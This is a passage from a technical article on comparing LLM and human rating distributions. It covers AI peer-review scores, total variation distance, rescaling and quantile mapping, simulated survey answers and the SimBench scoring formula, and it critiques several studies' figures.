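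The instructions to lower the score brought the averages closest together, which is unsurprising because they included roughly the human average. They also produced the worst ranking, with a correlation of 0.321. Subtracting exactly one point from every score would have left the ranking unchanged, but this prompt let the model decide how much to subtract from each paper. The ranking could have improved if the model had subtracted more from the papers that reviewers rated lower. The prompt also changed other instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop in correlation.

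The standard prompt, an instruction to write a balanced review, gave the best ranking despite a mean gap of 1.330 points. With the critical prompt, the mean gap was 0.58 points smaller, even though the instructions were to be sceptical but explicitly not to lower scores mechanically.

Mean absolute error can also improve while the ranking gets worse. DeepSeek also rated each paper's soundness from 1 to 4. On these ratings, the critical prompt had the smallest mean gap (−0.076) and the smallest mean absolute error (0.348) of the ten prompts, but it also had the lowest rank correlation (0.229, compared with 0.348 for the standard prompt). A model can keep its errors small by scoring papers near the human average, but those scores do little to separate better papers from worse ones.

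The confidence ratings are an extreme case. They were practically unrelated to the reviewers' confidence, with rank correlations between −0.007 and 0.046 under all ten prompts. But under the baseline prompt, DeepSeek's confidence differed from an individual reviewer's by 0.614 points on average, while two reviewers of the same paper differed by 0.783 points. A model that always answered 4 would come about as close. Given the distribution of human confidence ratings in *PRAIB*, it would differ from a randomly chosen human rating by 0.64 points on average, while two randomly chosen human ratings would differ by 0.87 points.

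*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) found that official conference guidelines brought AI reviews closest to human judgments and that strict rubric scoring made them worse. The ten prompts changed the rank correlation for overall ratings by only about 0.1. For DeepSeek, adding reviewer guidelines raised the rank correlation by just 0.015.

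The choice of model may matter more than the instructions. On 50 ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports rank correlations with the average human score ranging from 0.60 for one model to about zero for another. These estimates are imprecise because they come from so few papers.

Training on human ratings can also help. Qin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict a paper's average human rating. Its predictions for papers outside the training set had a rank correlation of 0.607 with the human averages. The text of the papers therefore contains information about the human ranking that DeepSeek did not capture with any of the prompts.

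### From the mean gap to TVD

Qin and colleagues don't report TVD, but the gap between the average LLM and human ratings gives a minimum. On a 1-to-10 scale, two averages can differ by at most nine times the TVD, so the baseline's gap of 1.460 points requires a TVD of at least 0.16. The minimum falls to 0.02 for the Area Chair prompt and 0.006 for the prompt that lowers scores. These minimums apply when every paper has the same weight in the pool of human ratings.

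A lower minimum does not mean that the TVD itself fell. If the model moved its 8s to 4s, the mean gap would shrink even if people gave few 4s.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports that ICLR reviewers in 2024 could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, while DeepSeek could give any whole number from 1 to 10. DeepSeek's share of 2s, 4s, 7s and 9s is therefore another lower bound on the TVD, because human reviewers could not give those scores. If a quarter of its scores under the Area Chair prompt were 4s, for example, the TVD would be at least 0.25, however close the averages were.

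A smaller mean absolute error and a better ranking do not imply a smaller TVD either. In the opening example, model B has the smaller mean absolute error and the better ranking of the two models, but the larger TVD. Calculating the TVD requires the share of papers that received each score.

### Rescaling and quantile mapping

Anyone who has human scores for some of the papers can also correct a model's scores afterwards. The simplest method matches their mean and spread to the human ones. It replaces each model score $A$ with

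$$A' = aA+b,\qquad a=\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_A},\qquad b=\mu_H-a\mu_A$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are those of the model's scores.

Quantile mapping matches the whole histogram. It finds the share of the model's scores that are at or below a given score, then replaces that score with the human score that has the same share at or below it:

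$$g(j)=F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of the model's scores up to $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ turns a share back into a human score.

In the next example, 20 percent of human scores are 3s, 30 percent are 5s, 30 percent are 6s and 20 percent are 8s. The model gives 2s, 7s, 8s and 9s.

| Model's score | Share of papers (%) | Matched mean and spread | The same, rounded | Quantile mapping |
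|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 30 | 5.7 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 30 | 6.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |

The original TVD is 0.80. Matching the mean and spread and then rounding to whole scores lowers it only to 0.70, because this method stretches and shifts the histogram without changing its basic shape. Quantile mapping lowers it to 0 here because the share of papers at each LLM score matches the share at the corresponding human score. But it cannot split a large group of papers with the same score, such as DeepSeek's many 8s in *PRAIB*.

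Neither method can place a paper above another that the model scored higher, because the multiplier $a$ is positive and $F_H^{-1}(F_J(j))$ never falls as $j$ rises. Both methods use only the model's score, so they add no information about which of two papers is better. Model A from the opening example already has the human mean, spread and histogram, so both methods would leave its scores unchanged and its ranking would still be reversed.

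The rank correlation can still change slightly if two scores merge, as 7 and 8 do after rounding in the table, because papers the model had ranked differently are then tied.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of correcting the scores of LLM judges on five datasets with five-point scales. They measured the mismatch between two distributions as the average distance ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. The median mismatch was about 0.36 points before correction. A linear rescaling fitted to the human histogram reduced it to 0.32, and quantile mapping to 0.26. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction, even though some methods could have reordered items.

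A correction can improve the ranking if it uses more information than the original score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first combines an LLM judge's scores for several traits of a text, using weights learned from human-labelled examples. It then maps the combined score to the distribution of human scores. Only the first step can change the order of the texts.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) argue that rank correlation is the only useful measure of accuracy for LLM scores, because a mathematical correction can fix the scale later. They tested six open-weight models on 2,267 British grant applications. Most of the models gave higher scores than the reviewers on average. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Its correlation with individual reviewers was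 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers.

Each Gemma score in that result is an average over ten differently worded prompts. Unlike rescaling, averaging can improve the ranking, because it reduces random variation between runs and separates applications that would tie on a single whole-number score.

*APRES* (2026) ranks papers without a shared rating scale. An LLM judge reads the reviews of two papers at a time and picks the better paper, and a rating system turns many such comparisons into a ranking. The ranking correlated with conference decisions, but without a shared scale there is no distribution of LLM ratings to compare with the human one.

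Thelwall and colleagues' argument works for a funder that needs only a ranking. A funder that rejects every application below a fixed score also needs the scale to be right, and must have enough human scores to correct it. The argument also depends on one correction suiting every application, which may not be true.

### Differences between research areas

Qin and colleagues checked this assumption for ICLR papers. They rescaled the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to match the human mean and spread, then compared seven research areas. All four models still scored papers on learning theory too low, by an average of 0.36 to 0.62 points, and papers on AI ethics and society too high. For papers on generative models and reinforcement learning, the average gap was at most 0.11 points.

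Such differences can make the overall ranking wrong even if the ranking within each area is perfect. Suppose reviewers give two theory papers a 6 and an 8 and two ethics papers a 5 and a 7, while a model gives the theory papers a 5 and a 7 and the ethics papers a 6 and an 8. The pooled TVD and the mean gap are both 0, and the rank correlation within each area is 1, but the rank correlation over all four papers is only 0.6.

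Adding a point to the theory papers and subtracting one from the ethics papers would raise it to 1. So correcting each area separately can improve the overall ranking, although a single correction for all papers cannot. Learning theory looks like a good candidate, since the models ranked papers within that area relatively well. But Qin and colleagues did not test separate corrections, and each one would need enough human scores from its own area.

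The models ranked papers on ethics and society less well. Average human scores were also less reliable for these papers than for papers on generative models, so disagreement among reviewers may partly explain the weaker match.

The gap between model and human scores was also 0.74 to 0.91 points higher, depending on the model, for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest. This comparison adjusts for research area, author characteristics and a prediction of the human rating. Titles also reflect what a paper is about, so the result does not establish that a longer title would raise a paper's score.

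### Accepted, poster and oral papers

Conference decisions are another way to test ranking. ICLR rejects most papers, accepts many as posters and selects a few for oral presentation. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, took 100 papers from each group at ICLR 2026, matched by topic, and removed any mention of the decision. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them using the same instructions and a scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

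| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated oral papers from posters. Gemini scored rejected papers as highly as the other two models scored accepted ones. It still separated the two groups, but applying the same cutoff to all three models would let through many more papers with Gemini's scores than with the others'.

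The human reviewers had two advantages in this comparison. Conferences base their decisions partly on reviewers' scores, so those scores necessarily track the decisions to some extent. Each human score is also an average over several reviewers, so it can take values such as 5.33 or 6.5, while each model gave one score from six options. A model that assessed the oral papers as slightly better might still have given most papers in both groups a 6.

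The paper's test statistics also do not match the 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers it lists. They match 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, which would make the tests less sensitive to a small difference between oral papers and posters. If the smaller counts are right, a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 79 percent of the time for GPT-5.4, 75 percent for Claude and 69 percent for Gemini, with ties counted as half. For human reviewers the figure is 92 percent.

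Not every study finds that AI reviewers can separate accepted from rejected papers. *PRISM* (2026) tested five automated reviewer systems on 600 papers from three conferences and reports that only the human scores differed between the two groups.

Sharma and colleagues found that an older model, GPT-4o, also distinguished poorly between weak and strong papers when it reviewed 540 papers from ICLR 2025. They used one human review of each paper to judge its quality and compared GPT-4o's score with the scores in the remaining human reviews. GPT-4o gave almost all papers, weak or strong, a score between 6 and 7, so it overrated weak papers most. Reviews written by people with some help from an LLM were also lenient towards weak papers, but they still distinguished them from strong ones.

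Rescaling such narrow scores to match the human spread would mostly magnify random differences. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the model's scores and 1.75 for human scores, rescaling multiplies every difference by 3.5. Two equally good papers that happened to get a 6 and a 7 would end up 3.5 points apart.

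## Simulated survey answers: how the model's distribution is obtained

An AI reviewer usually gives each paper one score, so its scores form a distribution only over many papers. With surveys, researchers can compare the human and model distributions for each question, because many people answer it and a model can produce a distribution of answers to it. Researchers can get the model's distribution in several ways, and the same model can seem close to the human distribution with one method and far from it with another.

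In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) test how well a model reproduces the opinion survey answers of a particular group, such as Republicans or people in Japan. Their benchmark measure is the TVD for each question, averaged over all questions for each group and then over the groups.

The benchmark uses three datasets. OpinionQA has 100 Pew Research Center survey questions on which American subgroups often disagree, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. GlobalOpinionQA has 100 questions on which countries differ widely, taken from two international surveys. The third dataset, NYT Book Opinions, is new. For each of 235 books, people read a summary and rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read the book. Each group gave only about 18 ratings per book, so these human distributions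 are noisy. If the four ratings are about equally common, even a perfect model would have an average TVD of about 0.16.

Meister and colleagues use "steering" to mean directing a model towards a group. In persona steering, the prompt asks the model to answer as the group would. Few-shot steering adds five similar questions with the group's actual answer distributions. A third condition gives the model only the question.

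### Token probabilities, sequences and percentages

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers usually get an answer distribution by labelling the options A, B, C and so on, and reading off the probabilities of those letters. Each probability is the chance that the model would give that answer in a single response at the standard sampling setting.

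In the second method, the model writes a sequence of 30 answers, which might begin ABBBAABD, as if it were drawing 30 people from the group. The share of each letter gives the distribution. In the third, called a verbalized distribution, the model writes the percentages directly, for example 25 percent for A and 45 percent for C.

A test with a biased coin compares the three methods. The model receives the coin's probability of landing heads and an instruction to simulate a flip, so it needs no outside knowledge. It should give the token for heads the stated probability. Meister and colleagues found that the token probabilities were far off, while the written sequences and the verbalized probabilities were much closer. Within a sequence, GPT-4's probability for heads changed from one position to the next, so the flips were not independent draws from the stated coin, even though the overall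 share of heads was about right.

The survey results show a similar split. The table averages over the three datasets, all groups, and the persona and few-shot conditions.

| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
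| Anthropic Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

A uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, scores 0.363. All three models that provide token probabilities do worse than this guess when their distributions are taken from those probabilities, but all five models do better than it with either of the other methods.

The method also changes which model is closest to the human distribution. With token probabilities, GPT-3.5 is the closest of the first three models and GPT-4 is the furthest. With verbalized distributions, the order is reversed. The distance therefore depends on the elicitation method as well as the model, and a comparison between two models is fair only if both used the same method.

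Token probabilities score badly mainly because they concentrate on one or two answers. A GlobalOpinionQA question on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable shows when this leads to a high TVD. The last two columns give the TVD for a model that puts all its probability on the country's most common answer and for a uniform guess.

| Country | Acceptable (%) | Unacceptable (%) | Not a moral issue (%) | Depends (%) | All on top answer | Uniform guess |
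|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1 | 95 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 67 | 6 | 25 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Britain | 39 | 9 | 47 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

For Britain, a model that correctly picks the most common answer does worse than one that ignores the question. The benchmark's questions were chosen because they divide people, which favours flat distributions.

Temperature scaling raises each token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution but leaves the order of the answers unchanged. With temperatures fitted to the human answers, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. This is a generous test, because a researcher who needs the simulation wouldn't have the human answers to fit the temperatures to.

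Llama's distance fell only to 0.469, which is odd. A very high temperature turns almost any distribution into a uniform one, so a full search over temperatures should never end much above 0.363, the uniform distribution's distance. The search may have stopped too early, or some options may have had no recorded probability.

### Personas and books

The effect of steering depends on the topic. On OpinionQA, adding a persona reduced the distance between GPT-4's verbalized distribution and the human distribution from 0.400 to 0.181. On the book data, a persona raised the distance from 0.230 to 0.248, and adding examples lowered it to 0.208.

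One reason is stereotyping. Models playing Democrats answered "very likely to read" 25 percent of the time and "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, while actual Democrats gave those answers 12 and 33 percent of the time. The uniform guess scores 0.223 on the books, and no model with a persona did better than that under any of the methods for producing the distribution.

Crowd workers did worse than GPT-4 at this task. Meister and colleagues asked them to estimate the answer distributions for OpinionQA and the books, and their average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 with verbalized distributions. They point out that nobody would run a survey by asking participants to guess what other people think, so beating this baseline is only a weak reason to use the model.

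### An impossible baseline

The benchmark also includes a "majority vote" baseline, which puts all the probability on the group's most common answer. If that answer has share $m$, the baseline gives it $1-m$ too much and the other answers $1-m$ too little in total, so its TVD is $1-m$. The baseline's average TVD is reported as 0.712 in the results table and 0.707 in the text, so the most common answer's share averaged about 29 percent.

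This does not fit the other figures, most clearly for the books, where every question has four options. There the majority-vote distance is 0.700, so the top rating's share, $m$, would average 30 percent. The TVD of a uniform guess is the sum of the amounts by which ratings exceed 25 percent. At most three of the four ratings can exceed 25 percent, each by at most $m-0.25$. The TVD is therefore at most $3(m-0.25)$ for each book and at most 0.15 on average, but the reported figure is 0.223.

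The overall figures, 0.712 and 0.363, are also inconsistent with each other if the questions have five or fewer options. In that case, at most four options can be above 20 percent, which limits the uniform distance to 0.35. A tighter calculation lowers the limit to 0.29.

The majority-vote figure is probably the wrong one. Democrats gave "very unlikely" a third of the time, so on average at least a third of them chose a book's most common rating. The majority-vote distance for this group therefore cannot exceed 0.67. If the uniform distance of 0.223 is correct, the true majority-vote distance for all groups on the books is between 0.53 and 0.68.

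The error makes token probabilities look better against the majority-vote baseline than they are. With a persona, GPT-4's token probabilities have a distance of 0.682 on the books, which is slightly better than the baseline's reported 0.700 but slightly worse than the highest value that baseline could actually have.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues call the difference between what a model can describe and what it can simulate the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They measure it as the percentage by which the sequence distance exceeds the verbalized distance. The gap was 9 percent for GPT-3.5, 21 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for Opus. Some of this is sampling error, because even 30 answers drawn from the human distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from it.

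The gap is much wider when a model gives one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, and repeated the request 200 times. It answered A every time. Swapping the percentages changed its answer to B, so the model used the instruction. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30 percent.

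They then tried ten prompts on five simple targets. The eight prompts that asked for one draw per call, including some with step-by-step reasoning, had average TVDs between 0.43 and 0.52. The two that asked for a description averaged 0.03.

Raising the temperature hardly helps. On some targets, the most probable answer was over a million times as probable as the second. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. At that maximum, the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 calls.

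The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make this worse. On a similar set of targets, Jang and colleagues compared three small models with their "base" versions, which had not had that training. The average TVD rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every intermediate version, the TVD rose at each of three training stages, from 0.24 to 0.44 overall. Further training of Qwen's base version on ordinary text and code did not increase its TVD.

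One plausible explanation is that assistant training rewards the single best response. A model then gets the highest reward by always repeating that response, which is the wrong behaviour for simulating a population. Assistant training cannot be the whole cause, because the base models were not good samplers either.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that most general-purpose models match people more closely with verbalized distributions than with repeated individual answers. Models built to imitate human behaviour tend to match people more closely with repeated answers. One such model, Centaur-70B, ranked second on repeated answers and last on verbalized distributions.

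Training a model directly on sampling also works. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt lists the target percentages and the model has to draw answers from them. Training a small Qwen model on this skill cut its median excess TVD, the paper's measure of error, from 0.26 to 0.03 on GlobalOpinionQA and from 0.48 to 0.15 on the book ratings. Because the prompt supplies the percentages, the test measures only how well the model samples, not whether it can predict a group's answers, such as what Democrats read.

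### What this does to simulated surveys

Many simulated surveys rely on the model's weaker skill, giving individual answers rather than estimating the whole distribution. Researchers ask the model to answer once as each of a set of invented respondents, then count the answers. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for 100 OpinionQA questions and 100 personas, and the average TVD from the Pew results was 0.46. When they instead asked for the whole population's distribution in a single request, without personas, the TVD was 0.22.

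The personas' answers varied too little. In a test of 100 combinations of persona and question, 57 gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions. Real people who share an age, income and party still disagree, and the simulation does not reproduce that disagreement. Choosing personas to match the actual survey respondents did not reduce the distance between the simulated and human distributions.

Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt lowered the TVD from 0.46 to 0.36. The starting distribution was so concentrated that almost any extra spread would have lowered the TVD, so the researchers also checked whether the new variation resembled real differences between people. Across questions, the correlation between the simulated and actual gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that the added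 variation was not just noise.

A researcher who needs individual answers can also draw them from the verbalized percentages with a random number generator. This avoids the sampling problem, but drawing the answer to each question independently would lose the correlations between one person's answers, so a simulated respondent might strongly support gun control on one question and oppose it on the next.

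*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best method depends on what the answers are for. It compares eight methods on ten open-weight models and four political surveys from the United States and Germany. Asking for a verbalized distribution for each simulated respondent and averaging the results came closest to the answers of subgroups such as women or residents of one state. Making the model choose one of the valid options was generally better for predicting a particular person's answer.

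Token probabilities were also sensitive to how the options were presented. When the researchers reversed the options or labelled them with letters, the answers from larger models agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.27 (1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). Kappa was 0.60 for verbalized distributions and 0.74 for a forced choice.

### The comparison on newer models

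*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same three datasets with six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With personas, the verbalized distributions had an average TVD of 0.288. GPT-4 averaged 0.249 in the same condition of the 2024 benchmark, so the newer models show no clear improvement, though the sets of countries differ somewhat.

Distributions taken from token probabilities have not come much closer to human ones either. Calculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues report, GPT-4.1's distance is 0.55 on OpinionQA, 0.70 on the books and 0.48 on GlobalOpinionQA. The average of 0.58 is almost the same as GPT-4's 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a lower distance of 0.34 on OpinionQA, so how much using token probabilities increases the distance still varies a lot between models.

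On average, token probabilities were more concentrated than human answers, and verbalized distributions were more spread out. Normalized entropy measures this spread, from 0 when one answer has all the probability to 1 when all answers are equally likely. It averaged 0.75 for people, 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for verbalized distributions.

Verbalized distributions are too flat, so they can match a group simply because that group's answers are also spread evenly. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how close their answers were to those of the model OLMo-3.1-32B, Mongolia came second. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolian answers are nearly uniform. The ranking used a distance that accounts for the order of the options, but TVD would also be small between two nearly flat distributions.

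The verbalized distribution and the token probabilities also have the same most common answer for only 72 percent of questions, so a verbalized distribution can be close to the human one even when the model usually gives a different answer if asked for just one. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two distributions. The mixture has the same top answer as the token probabilities for 96 percent of questions, but its TVD from the human distribution is higher, at 0.338. The mixture makes sense for predicting how a deployed model will answer, while the verbalized distribution alone is closer to public opinion.

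### Probabilities that do not add up to one

Token probabilities are simplest to use when each answer is a single letter. For longer answers, a researcher has to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which asked models about travel destinations, estimates that covering 300 airport codes this way would take 300 to 900 runs of the model for each distribution. When asked repeatedly for a single choice, the models named very few destinations, while one verbalized answer, in which a model writes out a distribution, covered about 35.

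Open-ended questions raise a further problem, because most of the model's probability may go to answers that are not on the list of human answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested a small Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. Jo calculated the model's probabilities only for the answers on the human list, and almost all of them were close to zero.

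TVD is defined for two sets of shares that each add up to one. If the human shares add up to one and the model's are all zero, the absolute differences add up to one, and half of that is 0.5. A model that almost never gives a listed answer therefore scores about 0.5, although two distributions with nothing in common have a TVD of 1. Jo notes that the score is capped in such cases and says that TVD is not the most suitable measure for these incomplete probabilities.

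Adding a category for "any other answer" solves the problem. The human share of this category is 0, and the model's share is the probability it doesn't give to the listed answers. Rescaling the listed probabilities to add up to one is also common, but the distance then ignores the probability the model gives to other answers. The next table shows all three calculations for a model that gives the listed answers in exactly the human proportions but also gives some probability to other answers.

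| Model's probability on listed answers | TVD formula on raw probabilities | With an "other" category | After rescaling to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0 |

The raw figure is always too low by half the missing probability, so it can hide progress as well as failure. After Jo trained the model on human answers, its raw distance averaged 0.45, which looks like a small improvement on the 0.5 before training. But if, for instance, the trained model put 40 percent of its probability on listed answers, the correct distance would have fallen from about 1 to 0.75.

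Rescaling hides how much probability the model put on outputs other than the valid answers. This also happens in multiple-choice surveys when researchers rescale the probabilities of the answer letters. For example, a model that was about to write "My answer is" may have put very little probability on any letter.

In a second experiment, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and rescaled the groups' probabilities to add up to one. This time the model's own answers defined the categories, so answers missing from the human list also counted. On about 30 percent of the questions, none of the untrained model's answers matched the human list, so the TVD was 1. Training reduced this share to 20 percent on new questions.

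## SimBench: scoring models against a uniform guess

A TVD is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the question was. For the alcohol question in the previous section, a uniform guess is 0.70 away from the answers in Pakistan and 0.36 away from those in Britain. A model with a TVD of 0.35 in both countries would have half the error of a uniform guess in Pakistan but would barely improve on one in Britain.

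Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, therefore score models by how much closer they come to people than a uniform guess does. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. Each prompt describes a group, such as American crowd workers, and the model has to predict how the group's answers are distributed. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's and $u$ the uniform one, the score is

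$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(p,u)}\right)$$

Suppose 60, 30 and 10 percent of people choose the three answers to a question, and a model predicts 80, 15 and 5 percent. The model's TVD is 0.20 and the uniform guess's is 0.267. The model's error is a quarter smaller, so its score is 25. A perfect match scores 100, a model no better than the guess scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

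The formula penalizes small errors too heavily when people are almost evenly split. If their shares are 36, 33 and 31 percent, the uniform guess has a TVD of only 0.027. A model with a TVD of 0.05, a small error by most standards, then scores about −88. The same TVD would give a score of 81 on the first question. If people split exactly evenly, the formula divides by zero.

### Dividing by the dataset average

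To avoid this, Hu and colleagues divide the model's TVD on each question by the uniform guess's average TVD over the whole dataset. The next table shows the effect for a dataset of only the two questions above.

| | People 60/30/10 | People 36/33/31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's TVD | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Uniform guess's TVD | 0.267 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| Score using each question's own baseline | 25 | −88 | −31 |
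| Score using the dataset average | −36 | 66 | 15 |

The average score is now 15 instead of −31, because the nearly even question no longer lowers it so much. This is more sensible, since the model's average TVD is 15 percent smaller than the uniform guess's.

But the score for a single question no longer shows whether the model beat the uniform guess. The model now scores −36 on the first question, where it beat the guess, and 66 on the second, where it did worse than the guess, which would score −82 and 82. Within a dataset, a higher score on one question than on another means only that the TVD was smaller. Two models can still be compared on the same question, because their TVDs are divided by the same number.

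The same reduction in TVD also adds more points in datasets where the uniform guess has a lower average TVD. Reducing the TVD by 0.05 adds 25 points where that average is 0.20, but only 10 points where it is 0.50. Models can therefore rank differently by score than by average TVD. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a slightly smaller average TVD than Gemma-3-12B-IT (0.263 compared with 0.267) but a lower score (16.56 compared with 18.62).

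### Scores of the 2025 models

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Its average TVD was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, and 34 of the 45 scored below 20. All 45 date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Ten models scored below zero. Three of them have a smaller average TVD than the uniform guess, although Hu and colleagues describe all ten as further from people, on average, than the guess. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has an average TVD of 0.317 and a score of −0.15. A model can have a smaller average TVD than the guess and still score below zero if it does badly on datasets where the guess does well, because an error of the same size lowers the score more there.

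SimBench also states that even the best model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. The score cannot show this, because it does not use the distance between the model's distribution and the uniform one. In the example with a score of 25, the model's 80/15/5 is closer to the human distribution (a distance of 0.20) than to the uniform one (0.467).

In practice, a model can't score 100, because the human shares come from limited samples. The dataset of gambles has about 17 answers per question. If people were evenly split between two gambles, a model that predicted the true shares exactly would still have an average TVD of about 0.10 from a sample of that size. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses a scale on which 100 means that the model is about as close to the human sample as another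 human sample of the same size would be.

Scores in SimBench varied a lot between datasets. The top five models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and how funny jokes are, they often did worse than the uniform guess. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it (39.46).

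The leading models also scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when they predicted the answers of a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

### Instruction tuning and human agreement

Instruction tuning is another name for the assistant training described in the previous section. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how far people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy,

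$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. It is 0.21 for a split of 95/3/2, 0.82 for 60/30/10 and almost 1 for 36/33/31.

Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to a 76/24 split on a question with two answers. When people disagreed more than that, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

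A regression on individual questions shows a similar pattern. As human entropy goes from 0 to 1, the TVD falls by about 0.25 for base models and rises by about 0.10 for tuned ones. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that base models represent the diversity of human opinion better. But a base model would show the same fall if its predictions were always fairly flat. Even the uniform guess, which contains no information about people, gets closer to their answers as they become more divided.

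Hu and colleagues also measured the two groups differently, using token probabilities for the base models and verbalized distributions for the tuned models. Verbalized distributions again scored better than token probabilities for every tuned model they checked, so part of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the method rather than the training.

Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in their sampling tests. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version, added it to the base model in steps, and kept the prompt the same. For Qwen2.5, the average TVD from the target was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125 percent of it. The probability of the model's most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95. This is strong evidence that tuning itself narrows a model's answers.

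Asking models for a random number is a simple way to see the narrowing. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the chosen numbers in every pair of base and tuned models measured, sometimes so far that the tuned model always gave the same number. With 30 numbers to choose from, six base models came within 7 percent of the maximum entropy. Tuned models differed in which number they favoured, and this could not be predicted from the base model's choices. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

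*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random values from a given distribution, found that tuning usually reduced the variety of the outputs but also led models to produce fewer values that the distribution did not allow. The tuned models matched the target distributions slightly better on one of the benchmark's measures.

### Separating the two effects

Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to separate the harm done by narrower predictions from the other effects of instruction tuning. The analysis splits the effect of tuning on the SimBench score into a part that works through the entropy of the model's prediction and a part that does not.

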